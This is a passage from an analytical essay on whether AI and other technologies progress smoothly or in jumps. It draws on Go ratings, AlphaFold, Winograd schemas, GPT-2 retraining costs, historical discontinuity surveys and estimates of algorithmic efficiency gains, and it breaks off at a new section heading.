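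The trend in Go ratings gave a better forecast than the people who expected programs to need another decade to surpass the best humans, including Coulom, who had invented the previous method. In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the ratings and expected programs to reach that point in four years, which Brundage, in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, counts as one year off. Christiano and colleagues discussed figures that also put the first AlphaGo close to the trend. Christiano estimated that it was four or five stones stronger than the best program of 2012, about four years earlier, and that one of those stones came from extra hardware. Yudkowsky doubted that the 2012 programs were as strong as their ratings implied. If they were weaker, the jump to AlphaGo was larger.

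computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* notes that programs at a November 2014 event ran on two-core laptops, whereas AlphaGo used 1,202 processors and 176 graphics processors against Fan Hui. Brundage points out that the smallest version of AlphaGo, with a single graphics processor, was only slightly stronger than the older programs Crazy Stone and Zen. More hardware alone raised AlphaGo's rating from about 2,200 Elo points to well over 3,000. Because nobody had run the older programs on comparable machines, Brundage could not tell how much of AlphaGo's lead came from its method.

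Go departed more clearly from trend after the famous matches. In October 2017 DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games and was rated about 2,000 points above the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui. Christiano used these ratings to estimate that Go ran about ten years ahead of trend, although he called the system AlphaZero. He allowed for the extra hardware used during play but not for training, in which AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games against itself over 40 days. AlphaGo Zero needed only four specialised chips to play, so much of the computation had moved from matches to training. Counting the training computation would shrink the departure from trend, but nobody in the exchange estimated by how much.

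In 2019 David Wu released KataGo, a Go program he had developed largely on his own. After 19 days of training on fewer than 30 graphics processors, it was stronger than Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, which had trained on about 2,000 for two weeks. Anyone with a decent home computer can now run KataGo. But in 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues found ways to make it misjudge encircled groups of stones, and a good amateur learned to beat strong Go programs using the same methods.

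### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding one protein's shape in the laboratory can take months or years. Every two years since 1994, a contest called CASP has tested how well programs can predict a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. The organisers choose proteins whose shapes laboratories have worked out but not yet published.

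The usual score, GDT, runs from 0 to 100. Assessors lay the predicted shape over the real one and find what percentage of the amino acids are within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their correct positions (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre). The score is the average of the four percentages, so a prediction with 40%, 65%, 85% and 95% would score about 71. John Moult, who co-founded CASP, has said a score of around 90 is comparable to laboratory results.

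For the hardest proteins, those with no similar known structure to copy from, the best median score was about 40 in 2016. DeepMind's AlphaFold reached nearly 60 at CASP13 in 2018. AlphaFold 2 reached 87 at CASP14 in 2020, and its median across all proteins was 92.4.

Both versions of AlphaFold rely on the older idea that if two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a mutation in the other that keeps them fitting together. A program can find positions that tend to change together by comparing related proteins from many species. The first AlphaFold used a neural network similar to those used for images to turn these patterns into likely distances between pairs of amino acids. A separate step then searched for a shape that fitted the distances.

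AlphaFold 2 outputs the positions of the atoms directly. It keeps one table about the related sequences and another about pairs of amino acids, and it repeatedly uses each to improve the other. Some of these updates involve three amino acids at once, because the distances between them have to be consistent. If A is 5 ångströms from B and B is 5 from C, then A can't be 20 from C. DeepMind trained the whole system together, using errors in the final shape to adjust every stage that led to it.

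More computing is unlikely to explain the result. Thompson and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in computing was associated with a gain of 6.7 points in protein prediction. At that rate, going from 60 to 87 points would take about 10,000 times as much computing. DeepMind said it trained AlphaFold 2 on the equivalent of 100 to 200 graphics processors over a few weeks.

Whether AlphaFold broke the trend depends on where the trend starts. A line through the 2016 and 2018 results would have predicted a score of about 80 in 2020, so AlphaFold 2 was less than a year early. But scores on the hardest proteins had hardly moved in the decade before 2016, and by that slower trend the 2018 result was many years early. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist who works on protein structure prediction, judged at the time that the first AlphaFold had made roughly two contests' worth of progress in one.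 The proteins change from contest to contest, so small differences in scores are unreliable.

In July 2021 DeepMind released the code for AlphaFold 2 and opened a public database with more than 350,000 predicted structures. That same month a group at the University of Washington published RoseTTAFold, a program that came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy. A year later the database held over 200 million structures, whereas laboratories had determined fewer than 200,000 in about fifty years. A biologist who would once have needed months in the laboratory to determine a structure can now often start with a free prediction.

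But the prediction may not be good enough. When the database opened, AlphaFold 2 had predicted the positions of only 58% of the amino acids in human proteins with confidence, partly because some stretches of protein have no fixed shape. In 2023 Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared predictions with experimental data and found that even those with very high confidence scores were sometimes wrong. They recommended treating the predictions as hypotheses to test. AlphaFold 2 also usually gives one shape for a protein that may switch between several, and it predicts the effects of single mutations poorly. RNA structures were even harder to predict. At CASP15 in 2022, teams that relied on human expertise predicted them better than deep-learning programs did.

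### Winograd schemas

Yudkowsky's 2017 essay includes a forecast precise enough to check. He asked a panel of prominent AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, one of them chose Winograd schemas, on which programs then scored 50 to 60%. The researcher was "quite confident" that scores would not reach 80 or 90% in that time, whatever techniques people used.

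A Winograd schema is a question about what a pronoun refers to. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" refers to the trophy. Changing "big" to "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase. Hector Levesque proposed these questions in 2011 as a test of common sense, because the grammar is the same in both versions and a reader has to know something about trophies and suitcases to answer. Random guessing gets 50% right. Most early programs either looked up facts in hand-built collections of knowledge or searched the web for similar sentences.

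In 2018 Trieu Trinh and Quoc Le of Google tried a much simpler method. They replaced the pronoun with each candidate and used a language model to compare the resulting sentences. If the model gives the words "is too big" a higher probability after "because the trophy" than after "because the suitcase", the method chooses the trophy. The language model had only learned to predict ordinary text, and the method got 63.7% of a standard set of 273 questions right. OpenAI's GPT-2, a larger language model, reached 70.7% in February 2019.

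According to Yudkowsky, the forecast period had about a year left in October 2017, so it ended in late 2018 or early 2019. The researcher was right, but the same forecast with a three-year deadline would have failed. In July 2019, Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues reached 90.1% by further training a pretrained language model on about 40,000 similar questions.

The extra training soon became almost unnecessary. In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 88% without any training aimed at the schemas, although OpenAI warned that some of the questions might have appeared in the text it had learned from. There was hardly any earlier trend in scores, because researchers had held only one formal contest, in 2016, where the best score was 58% on a different set of questions. Vid Kocijan and colleagues, in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), accepted that language models had beaten the test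 but denied that this meant they had common sense. But the researcher's forecast was about the score, and a general method raised it without anyone solving the problem that the test was supposed to measure.

### What it costs to train GPT-2 again

GPT-2 is also a good test of Yudkowsky's five-year rule, that one computer science graduate can do in a week anything the whole research community could do with neural networks five years earlier. It was one of the best language models in the world when OpenAI announced it in February 2019, and people have since published the cost of training models of similar quality:

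| Date | Who trained it | Hardware and time | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | OpenAI | 32 Google TPU chips, 7 days | $43,000 |
| August 2019 | Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen | Donated cloud computing | $50,000 |
| July 2024 | Andrej Karpathy | 8 Nvidia H100s, 24 hours | $672 |
| January 2026 | Andrej Karpathy | 8 Nvidia H100s, 3 hours | $73 |
| March 2026 | Andrej Karpathy | 8 Nvidia H100s, 1.8 hours | $43 |

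The first figure is Karpathy's later estimate from rental prices, and the last assumes the same hourly price as in January. The cost fell about a thousandfold in seven years, or about 2.6-fold a year. Cheaper computing, better training methods and better data all contributed. The last improvement in the table came from an AI agent that Karpathy let experiment with his training code for about two days. It found around 20 changes that together cut training time by 11%.

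By this measure the rule holds up well. Five years and five months after GPT-2's announcement, Karpathy could train its equal in a day for less than $1,000. As a co-founder of OpenAI, he isn't a typical graduate, but he published his code, and a student could run it. The costs cover only the final run, not the failed experiments. The later models also didn't copy GPT-2 exactly. Karpathy counted a model as equal when it matched GPT-2 on standard tests, and the 2026 models learned from text that other people had filtered using newer language models.

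The second row of the table complicates this success. Gokaslan and Cohen, who had just finished master's degrees, reproduced GPT-2 only six months after OpenAI announced it. Recent graduates had the necessary skill almost at once, but the computing took five years to become cheap. Yudkowsky had attributed the rule to better tools that make difficult work easy, which fits AlexNet and Caffe better than it fits GPT-2.

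The other cases mostly fit if the graduate may use published models. Within five years, anyone could download a strong Go program, predict a protein's shape, or have a language model answer Winograd schemas. The cases fit less well if the graduate must train the systems from scratch. Wu's training run for KataGo would cost about $40,000 at $3 per processor-hour. In 2024 a team at Nvidia cut the main stage of AlphaFold 2's training to ten hours on 2,080 H100s, a run that would cost about $60,000 at the same rate.

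The rule is weaker for results that were expensive to begin with. Yudkowsky proposed five years when people could still remember a research team winning ImageNet with two gaming cards. If costs keep falling by a factor of 2.6 a year, a training run that costs C today will fall to a budget of B after ln(C/B)/ln 2.6 years. A $43,000 run would take about four years to fall to $1,000 (GPT-2 took closer to five, because more of the fall came late). GPT-3's training in 2020, which an outside estimate put at $4.6 million, would take almost nine years to fall that far, and a $100 million run would take twelve. These figures assume that every model gets cheaper as fast as GPT-2 did, which nobody has shown.

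## Surveys of many technologies over time

To find out how often a new method breaks a trend, researchers have to collect records for many technologies and measure them all the same way. Several groups have done this, and their results at first seem to conflict. One survey found jumps equal to centuries of progress, another found long standstills between sudden improvements, and a third found that a simple trend line with some noise forecasts costs fairly well.

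### Ten jumps of more than a century

AI Impacts started its collection in 2015 to help judge whether AI was likely to progress in jumps. Its researchers listed inventions that looked like sudden breaks, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin, and asked the public to suggest more. They then looked for something measurable about each one, such as the pounds of cotton a person could gin in a day. This gave them 38 trends in 21 areas.

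Twenty of the 38 trends contained at least one discontinuity of more than ten years, and 15 contained one of more than a hundred. But many trends had been so irregular beforehand that it was unclear what to extrapolate. The group therefore called a jump robust only if it judged that the new point lay well outside any plausible continuation of the past. Of the 39 jumps of more than a century, 14 were robust. They occurred in 12 trends (32%), and ten events produced them:

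| Event | Record it broke | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| SS Great Eastern, 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 |
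| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The ceramic YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Temperature of superconduction | 140 |

About half of these jumps came from a method that was new to the task. The clearest examples are the first telegraph cable, the transatlantic flight, nuclear weapons, the missile and the ceramic. Others happened mainly because someone decided to build something much bigger. According to *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), the Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, apparently because its engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought such a large ship was a good idea. Its owners never filled its holds and ran it at a loss for years. The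 Paris Gun fired shells about 25 miles up, compared with a previous record of around one mile, but the shells were small and too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time before anyone thought it worth building.

Some new methods did not cause a jump. Penicillin did not bring American syphilis deaths down more than ten years ahead of the trend. Breech-loading rifles, which load from the rear of the barrel, seem to have fired no faster than some existing guns.

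The discovery of ceramic superconductors is the case closest to Yudkowsky's argument. A superconductor carries electricity without resistance, but only below a certain temperature. After the first discovery in 1911, the record temperature rose by about 0.4 kelvins a year. Physicists understood a theory from 1957 to rule out superconduction above about 30 kelvins. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at around that temperature, and a year later they found a related one that worked at over 90 kelvins. The record then rose by 5.7 kelvins a year. A forecast based on either the old trend or the supposed limit would have been badly wrong.

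### Gradual progress that arrives all at once

Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but their speed didn't count towards the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. Grace points out that the Wright Flyer's top speed of 30 miles per hour would have put it only about six years ahead of the ocean liners. In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed in about 16 hours, at roughly four times the speed of the fastest liner, so the record jumped even though aeroplane speeds had risen gradually over 16 years.

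The missile was even easier to foresee. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it has to travel at roughly 7,000 knots or more to cross the Atlantic. Someone who saw that rockets were improving faster than aeroplanes could have forecast that the record for crossing speed would jump as soon as rockets had the range. They would have had to follow rockets to see this, because earlier crossing speeds showed no sign of the jump.

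The size of a jump can also depend on the exact task. The first transatlantic cable took 16 hours to carry 98 words. It was two thousand years ahead of the trend set by ships for sending a 140-character message, but a ship would have been quicker for a message of more than about 1,400 words.

### How to read the frequencies

On average, each trend had about one large robust jump per thousand years. These jumps accounted for 14% of a trend's progress on average, and 38% in trends that had at least one. Most progress therefore came from smaller or less clear-cut advances, even though the survey collected trends suspected of having jumps. Many of those advances surely involved new methods too, but the survey doesn't record how many did.

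AI Impacts describes its frequencies as a loose upper bound because it looked for trends likely to contain jumps. A random sample of technologies would presumably contain fewer. However, the group followed some trends for only a short time and may have missed jumps outside that period, which would make its frequencies too low.

The yearly rate also depends on the averaging method. Giving every trend equal weight yields 0.001, while pooling the years of all the trends yields about 0.0002, because a few of the histories go back thousands of years and have very little early data. Nine of the ten events took place between 1858 and 1987, so an average over millennia probably understates the recent rate for trends like these.

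The kind of measure made a large difference:

| Kind of measure | Example | Trends | With a jump of over 10 years | With a jump of over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product feature | Ship size | 16 | 13 | 11 |
| Technical feature | Light intensity | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Product performance | Cotton ginned per person per day | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Other | Total book production | 8 | 1 | 1 |

A feature here is a desirable quality that falls well short of the product's whole purpose, while a performance measure comes close to capturing that purpose. Progress on features is probably less smooth because one determined builder can break a record by sacrificing everything else, as Brunel did with profit and the German army did with accuracy. Competition tends to keep progress smooth when a measure captures what customers want, as Christiano argued.

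However, the comparison rests on little data. If large jumps were equally common in every kind of trend, six trends chosen at random would still contain none about 5% of the time. The feature trends are also not independent. Four of them track the heights of structures, so a single tall building can cause a jump in several at once.

### A count that didn't start from suspected jumps

The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors had presumably not been thinking about discontinuities. He read briefly about each one and judged whether its progress had included a jump. He thought that 19 had one, 13 might have, and 18 probably didn't. He called the jump big for 12 of the 50 technologies (24%).

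Sempere guessed that about a third of his big jumps would prove large and robust under stricter study. That would be 4 technologies in 50, or 8%, which is a quarter of the share AI Impacts found among its trends. The comparison is rough because a technology has many measurable qualities and may jump in one while the others change smoothly.

Sempere suspected that his judgements were generous, and they probably were. AI Impacts had studied eight of the same technologies and found a discontinuity in only three, while he had marked almost all eight as plausible big jumps. Sempere also estimated a yearly rate. He counted from 1750 or from the start of the technology, whichever was later, and found an average wait of 88 years before the first big jump. This gives a chance of about 1% a year, but only for technologies that eventually had a big jump, because the average excludes those that never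 did.

### Waiting for the next step

Marketing researchers study how technologies improve because companies have to decide which of several rival technologies to back. Many of them expected a technology's performance to follow an S-curve. In 2005 Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis examined 14 technologies in four markets and found that progress looked more like a staircase, with long periods of no improvement followed by sharp jumps. A manager who expects an S-curve could easily mistake the first flat period for the technology's limit.

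In *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (2012), Sood, James and colleagues turned this pattern into a forecasting model called Step And Wait (SAW). They collected 804 technology-years of data on 25 technologies in six markets: lighting, computer memory, monitors, printers, data transfer and car batteries. For each technology they recorded the best performance of any product on sale, such as the most light per watt from a lamp. Any improvement, however small, counted as a step, and every year without one as part of a wait.

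One half of the model predicts the size of the next step and the other half predicts how long it will take to arrive. Each combines a technology's own history with the histories of the others. In its simplest form, if a technology has taken n steps that add up to S on a logarithmic scale, the expected size of the next step is

M(c + S) / (Mn + d)

where M, c and d are constants that the researchers estimate from the other technologies. For a technology that has not yet taken a step, this is Mc/d, the typical first step elsewhere. As the steps accumulate, the estimate approaches S/n, the technology's own average. The wait has a formula of the same form, with its own constants. A fuller version adjusts both predictions for circumstances such as the technology's age and the number of its rivals.

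The typical size of an improvement and the wait between improvements vary enormously by technology. The model's averages are a 12% gain every 20 years for incandescent lamps, 42% every 15 months for magnetic storage, and a ninefold gain about every two years for fibre optics.

To test the model, Sood and colleagues hid each technology's last five years, 2005 to 2009, and forecast them. They compared SAW with Moore's law, which assumes steady exponential growth, with three kinds of S-curve (logistic, Bass and Gompertz), and with other models that allow irregular steps or changes. They also included the assumption that nothing would improve. The table gives the median error on a logarithmic scale:

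| Forecast | Error without circumstances | Error with circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Step And Wait | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| No change | 0.24 | – |
| Gupta (irregular steps) | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Logistic S-curve | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Bass S-curve | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Gompertz S-curve | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Tobit II (irregular steps) | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Moore's law | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Regression on yearly changes | – | 0.55 |

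An error of 0.20 in natural logarithms is a factor of about 1.2, and an error of 0.45 is a factor of about 1.6. SAW had the smallest error by this measure. But when the researchers expressed errors as a percentage of each technology's level, the version with circumstances tied with Moore's law and two of the S-curves.

Assuming no progress also beat every model except SAW, which suggests that much of SAW's success came from correctly predicting no progress. SAW was best or tied for best on ten of the 25 technologies, and on five of these its average error was zero to two decimal places. At least one rival model also scored zero on each of the five, so these technologies most likely did not improve. For light-emitting diodes, SAW was off by a factor of four on average, and no model came within a factor of three. The test is good evidence that waits between improvements are common, but much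 weaker evidence that anyone can tell when a large step is coming.

The results count against treating Moore's law as a general law of technology, because almost all the technologies grew considerably more slowly than it implies. Even magnetic storage took 28 months to double, compared with 13 months under Kryder's law, a version of Moore's law for hard disks.

In markets with more rival technologies, improvements were smaller, which fits Christiano's argument that competition makes progress smooth. But the gaps between improvements were longer, which complicates that argument. Sood and colleagues think the rivals may have been dividing a limited supply of money and researchers.

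### Costs as a random walk

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, had much more success with exponential trends. They studied what products cost rather than how well they performed, and they described each product's history with one equation:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here yₜ is the logarithm of the unit cost in year t, μ is the average yearly change (negative if the product is getting cheaper), and nₜ is a random shock. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. It differs from a straight line with noise around it because the shocks last. If a new process unexpectedly cuts the cost by 30% this year, next year's forecast starts from the lower cost rather than returning to the old line.

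The forecast for τ years ahead is today's value plus τ times the average change over the past m years. Farmer and Lafond worked out how wrong such a forecast should be. If K is the estimated size of a typical yearly shock, the expected squared error, in units of K², is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The term τ accounts for the new shock that each future year brings. The term τ²/m accounts for error in the estimated trend. The forecaster has only m years of data from which to estimate the slope, and any error in it produces a larger forecast error the further she extends the line. The fraction in front allows for uncertainty about K. With five past changes, the typical error is about 1.5K one year ahead, 7.7K ten years ahead and 14K twenty years ahead. With thirty past changes, it is about 1.1K, 3.8K and 6K at the same horizons.

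Farmer and Lafond tested their formula for the size of forecast errors by hindcasting, which means making forecasts from the data available at a past date and checking them against what happened. They made 6,391 forecasts of up to twenty years for 53 products, each using only the previous five yearly changes. The squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. After they added one number for this tendency, the same for every product, the predicted errors matched the real ones well at almost every horizon.

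For solar panels, this method projected a price fall of about 10% a year from 2013, with a 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. The central forecast for 2030 was about 15 cents per watt, down from 82. The 95% prediction range ran from about an eighth of that forecast to nearly eight times it, so this kind of trend extrapolation quantifies the uncertainty but is not precise over 17 years.

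Farmer and Lafond accept that trends sometimes break, and their data include several clear examples. But they think such breaks are "not so large and so common as to over-ride our ability to forecast". They didn't model the breaks separately, but the forecast errors include them. At long horizons, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, whereas anyone who expects new methods to beat the trend would predict faster progress. Up to 11 years ahead, though, the difference could have been chance.

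This is the best evidence in any of the surveys that past trends already contain the effect of new methods, but it has limits. The researchers started with 66 products and dropped 13, including crude oil and nuclear electricity, because their costs had not clearly fallen. They used each product's full history to decide this, which a forecaster at the time could not have done. Of the 53 that remained, 39 were chemicals or metals. The smaller group of fast-moving products, such as transistors and DNA sequencing, was less predictable. Across the whole collection, products whose costs fell faster had larger yearly shocks.

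The method would also work poorly in a field where gains are rare and large. In the earlier example of a field that makes three tenfold gains per decade, about 22% of five-year periods contain no gain. Someone using data from such a period would estimate both the drift and the typical shock as zero, and would forecast no change with complete confidence. Farmer and Lafond found little sign of unusually frequent extreme shocks in their data, so few of their products can have behaved like this, but other technologies might.

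In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) tested whether knowing how much of a product has been made helps to forecast its cost. An experience curve assumes that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production to date doubles. For 51 products and technologies, these curves forecast about as well as a simple time trend, because total production usually grows exponentially. For example, if each 1% increase in total production lowers cost by 0.3%, and total production grows by 20% a year, then cost falls by roughly 6% a year, and both methods fit that decline. Such data can therefore support a forecast without showing how much of the fall in cost came from repeated effort and how much from new methods.

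### One history, three descriptions

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Suppose a lamp's brightness doubles in a single step every five years and doesn't change in between. For Sood and colleagues, this is a series of steps, each preceded by four flat years. Farmer and Lafond's equation describes the same history as average growth of 0.14 a year in natural logarithms, with a typical yearly shock of 0.31. A flat year is then an ordinary below-average year that needs no special explanation.

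AI Impacts would find no discontinuity in it. Each doubling is worth five years of progress at the average rate. If the last data point before the step is one year old, the step comes four years early, which is too little for the group to count. If the last data point is the previous step, five years earlier, the jump is zero. All three descriptions are accurate, and they would lead to similar forecasts for twenty years from now but different forecasts for next year.

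The data also differ. The best product on the market can only improve or stay the same, so a record of best performance will have flat stretches if it is updated often enough. A yearly average cost is smoother because it mixes many sales and because a cheaper process lowers it gradually as manufacturers adopt it. Sood and colleagues also had to assume that companies announce every improvement and that no small improvements happen between steps. If either assumption is wrong, the waits would look longer than they were.

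What a series tracks matters even more for studying new methods. Sood and colleagues tracked each technology separately, so none of the steps in their data is a switch from one technology to another. They do describe one such switch, in monitors. Liquid-crystal displays first overtook cathode-ray tubes in 1996, fell behind again for a few years, and pulled decisively ahead in 2001. Sony was still investing in tubes after 1996. Most of AI Impacts' series track the record performance, whichever technology set it, so they can show what happens when a new method takes over. Farmer and Lafond's data track what products cost, so a new process shows up only if it changes the cost.

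The surveys support forecasting a measure with a long history by extrapolating its past trend, with wide margins of error. Forecasters should expect flat years and uneven gains, and assign a small probability to a sudden jump equal to decades or more of progress at the past rate. That probability should be higher if the measure tracks a feature that few people have seriously tried to improve.

### Firsts that never enter the data

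None of these surveys covers tasks that go from impossible to possible. Farmer and Lafond's method requires a price, so somebody must already be making the product. Sood and colleagues measured each technology against its own performance in its first year on the market. AI Impacts needs earlier data points to extrapolate from, so the transatlantic telegraph is on its list only because ships were already carrying messages across the ocean.

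When no older method could do a task, the data begin with the first success. The group's series of airspeed records starts in 1903, the year of the Wright brothers' first flight. The invention of the aeroplane does not count as a jump in that series, because there was no earlier airspeed to compare it with. Yet this is the kind of event that Wilbur Wright misjudged and that Yudkowsky's argument is about.

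To survey cases where a new method made an impossible task routine, researchers would have to start from a list, made at some past date, of tasks that nobody could do at the time. They would then record which tasks became possible and when, and which are still impossible. None of these researchers compiled such a survey.

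## Comparisons that change only the method, the software or the score

Historical records rarely show what caused a jump, because methods, budgets and ways of measuring tend to change together. AI researchers can often separate these causes by retraining an old design, running the same trained model in two programs, or scoring the same answers by two rules.

### Measuring a method by the compute it saves

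Researchers usually measure a better training method by the compute it saves. If an old method needs 12 units of compute to reach some level of performance and a new one needs 3, the new method is four times as efficient. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, applied this measure to hundreds of published language models. They estimated that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

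In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of that gain using ablations, which involve replacing one part of a modern system with an older version and measuring how much more compute the system then needs. They tested several parts of a small transformer this way, including how it keeps track of word order and the rule that adjusts its weights during training. Most of the newer parts reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

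Together, all the tested changes, including the earlier switch to transformers, produced a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the separately measured gains would have given 21.7. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, which might run worse than a complete Model T. Including published estimates for three improvements they didn't test brings the total to about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

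### Gains that grow with scale

Some of the missing gain may come from methods that help more as compute grows. Before transformers, the leading language models were recurrent networks called LSTMs, which read text one token at a time and carry a running memory forward. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of various sizes and measured their loss, a number that falls as a model gets better at predicting text. They subtracted 1.9, their estimate of the loss that no model can avoid, and fitted a line to each kind of network. For C operations of training compute, the fits for an LSTM and for a transformer much like the 2017 original are:

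LSTM: remaining loss = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Transformer: remaining loss = 74.9 × C^(−0.089)

The transformer starts from a higher loss, but its loss falls faster. Setting the two lines equal gives the compute that an LSTM needs to match it:

| Operations used to train the transformer | Compute an LSTM needs, as a multiple |
|---|---|
| 10¹² | 0.7 |
| 10¹⁴ | 3 |
| 10¹⁶ | 14 |
| 10¹⁸ | 62 |
| 10²² | 1,300 |

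A team that compared the two at 10¹² operations would have rejected the transformer. Every hundredfold increase in compute multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 4.5. Only the 10¹⁶ row is close to what the researchers tested, and the other rows are extrapolations. The fitted runs used 10¹⁶ to not much more than 10¹⁷ operations, and the largest model had 29 million parameters.

The last row also assumes that developers divide their compute well between a larger model and more training text, which they probably didn't do at first. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues published a rule that developers with ten times the compute should train a model about 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as much text. Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and text should grow about equally. Gundlach and colleagues therefore split the gain at 2023 budgets into a factor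 of 352 for switching to transformers under the old rule and a factor of 3.7 for correcting the rule. Everything else they counted added a factor of 2.6, for a total gain of about 3,360 times. On a logarithmic scale, the first two changes make up 88% of the total.

These multipliers are very uncertain. Varying the difference between the two exponents by up to 25% in either direction makes the total range from 485 to about 36,000, even with the lines held in place at 10¹⁶ operations. Researchers have also spent far less effort tuning large LSTMs than tuning transformers, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The finding that the transformer's advantage grows with scale is much more secure than any estimate of how large that advantage was in 2023.

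At 2017 budgets, the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of about 77, and the saving grew gradually to 1,300-fold as developers bought more compute. A chart of compute saved over time would therefore show no single 1,300-fold jump, and it can look like a steady supply of inventions when it mostly shows one invention and a growing budget. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with mixture-of-experts models, which are transformers that use only part of their network for each token. They estimate that these models' advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year as budgets grow, but that their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two.

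This weakens one argument for extrapolation, that a smooth trend must already contain a regular supply of new methods. It also gives extrapolators another argument, that the trend can continue for years without any new method if compute keeps growing. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) quotes an earlier version of the Gundlach study, which put the gain from 2017 to 2025 at 21,400-fold, but at only 155-fold if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations.

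Small tests can also err in the other direction. Forethought cites a study in which filtering the training text helped when compute was scarce but hurt when it was plentiful. Gundlach and colleagues credit mixture-of-experts models with a constant factor of two, but the advantage may grow with scale. Two other studies put it at 7-fold and 20-fold in larger training runs.

### How fast methods improve each year

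Estimates of the yearly saving vary so much that a forecaster can find one to support almost any view:

| Source | Compute saved per year | Range given |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, controlled training runs | 1.6-fold | 1.5 to 1.65 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolated experiments | 2.1-fold | – |
| Ho's 2024 study, published models | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), combined benchmarks | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
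| Epoch AI, Ho's personal guess | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI, catching up with existing models | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |

After five years, the lowest of these rates would save about tenfold and the highest about 3 million-fold.

The 6-fold estimate comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They put 179 models on one scale of capability by combining 38 benchmarks, and then assumed that

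capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k measures how much extra compute helps and b how good the methods are. For leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. They estimated k at 0.168 from families of models trained in the same way but at different sizes. The yearly saving is then e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. But one family of models gave 4 and another gave 20. The formula also assumes that a better method saves the same proportion at every scale, which is exactly what the LSTM comparison contradicts. Ho and colleagues say they did not have enough data to test that assumption.

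MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly developers can match an existing capability with less compute, which is easier than reaching a new one. For example, they can train a small model on the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. Ho's example in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. This method doesn't help developers build a better teacher. The 60 in MIRI's title is one of several results from its data, and the 20 in the table is the MIRI author's overall expectation for the next year.

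Ho guesses that training becomes 10 times as efficient each year, but he doubts that better algorithms alone could explain this. At that rate, training DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as training GPT-2, which was released almost six years earlier, yet the two models are not that different in design. He thinks better training data explains much of the gain.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published training recipe and a public collection of text for each of several years from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on combinations of the two. At 10¹⁹ operations, the newest text gave a 12-fold gain over the oldest, and the newest recipe only a 3.7-fold gain. Together they gave a gain of about 15-fold (1.57-fold a year for six years), much less than the 44-fold expected from multiplying the separate gains.

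Choosing and filtering text is a method too, so this shows that the important methods may be dull, not that methods matter less than people thought. Patel and Han also warn that their experiment undervalues work on models, because much of that work kept very large training runs from failing, a benefit that a test on small models doesn't measure.

### One model in two harnesses

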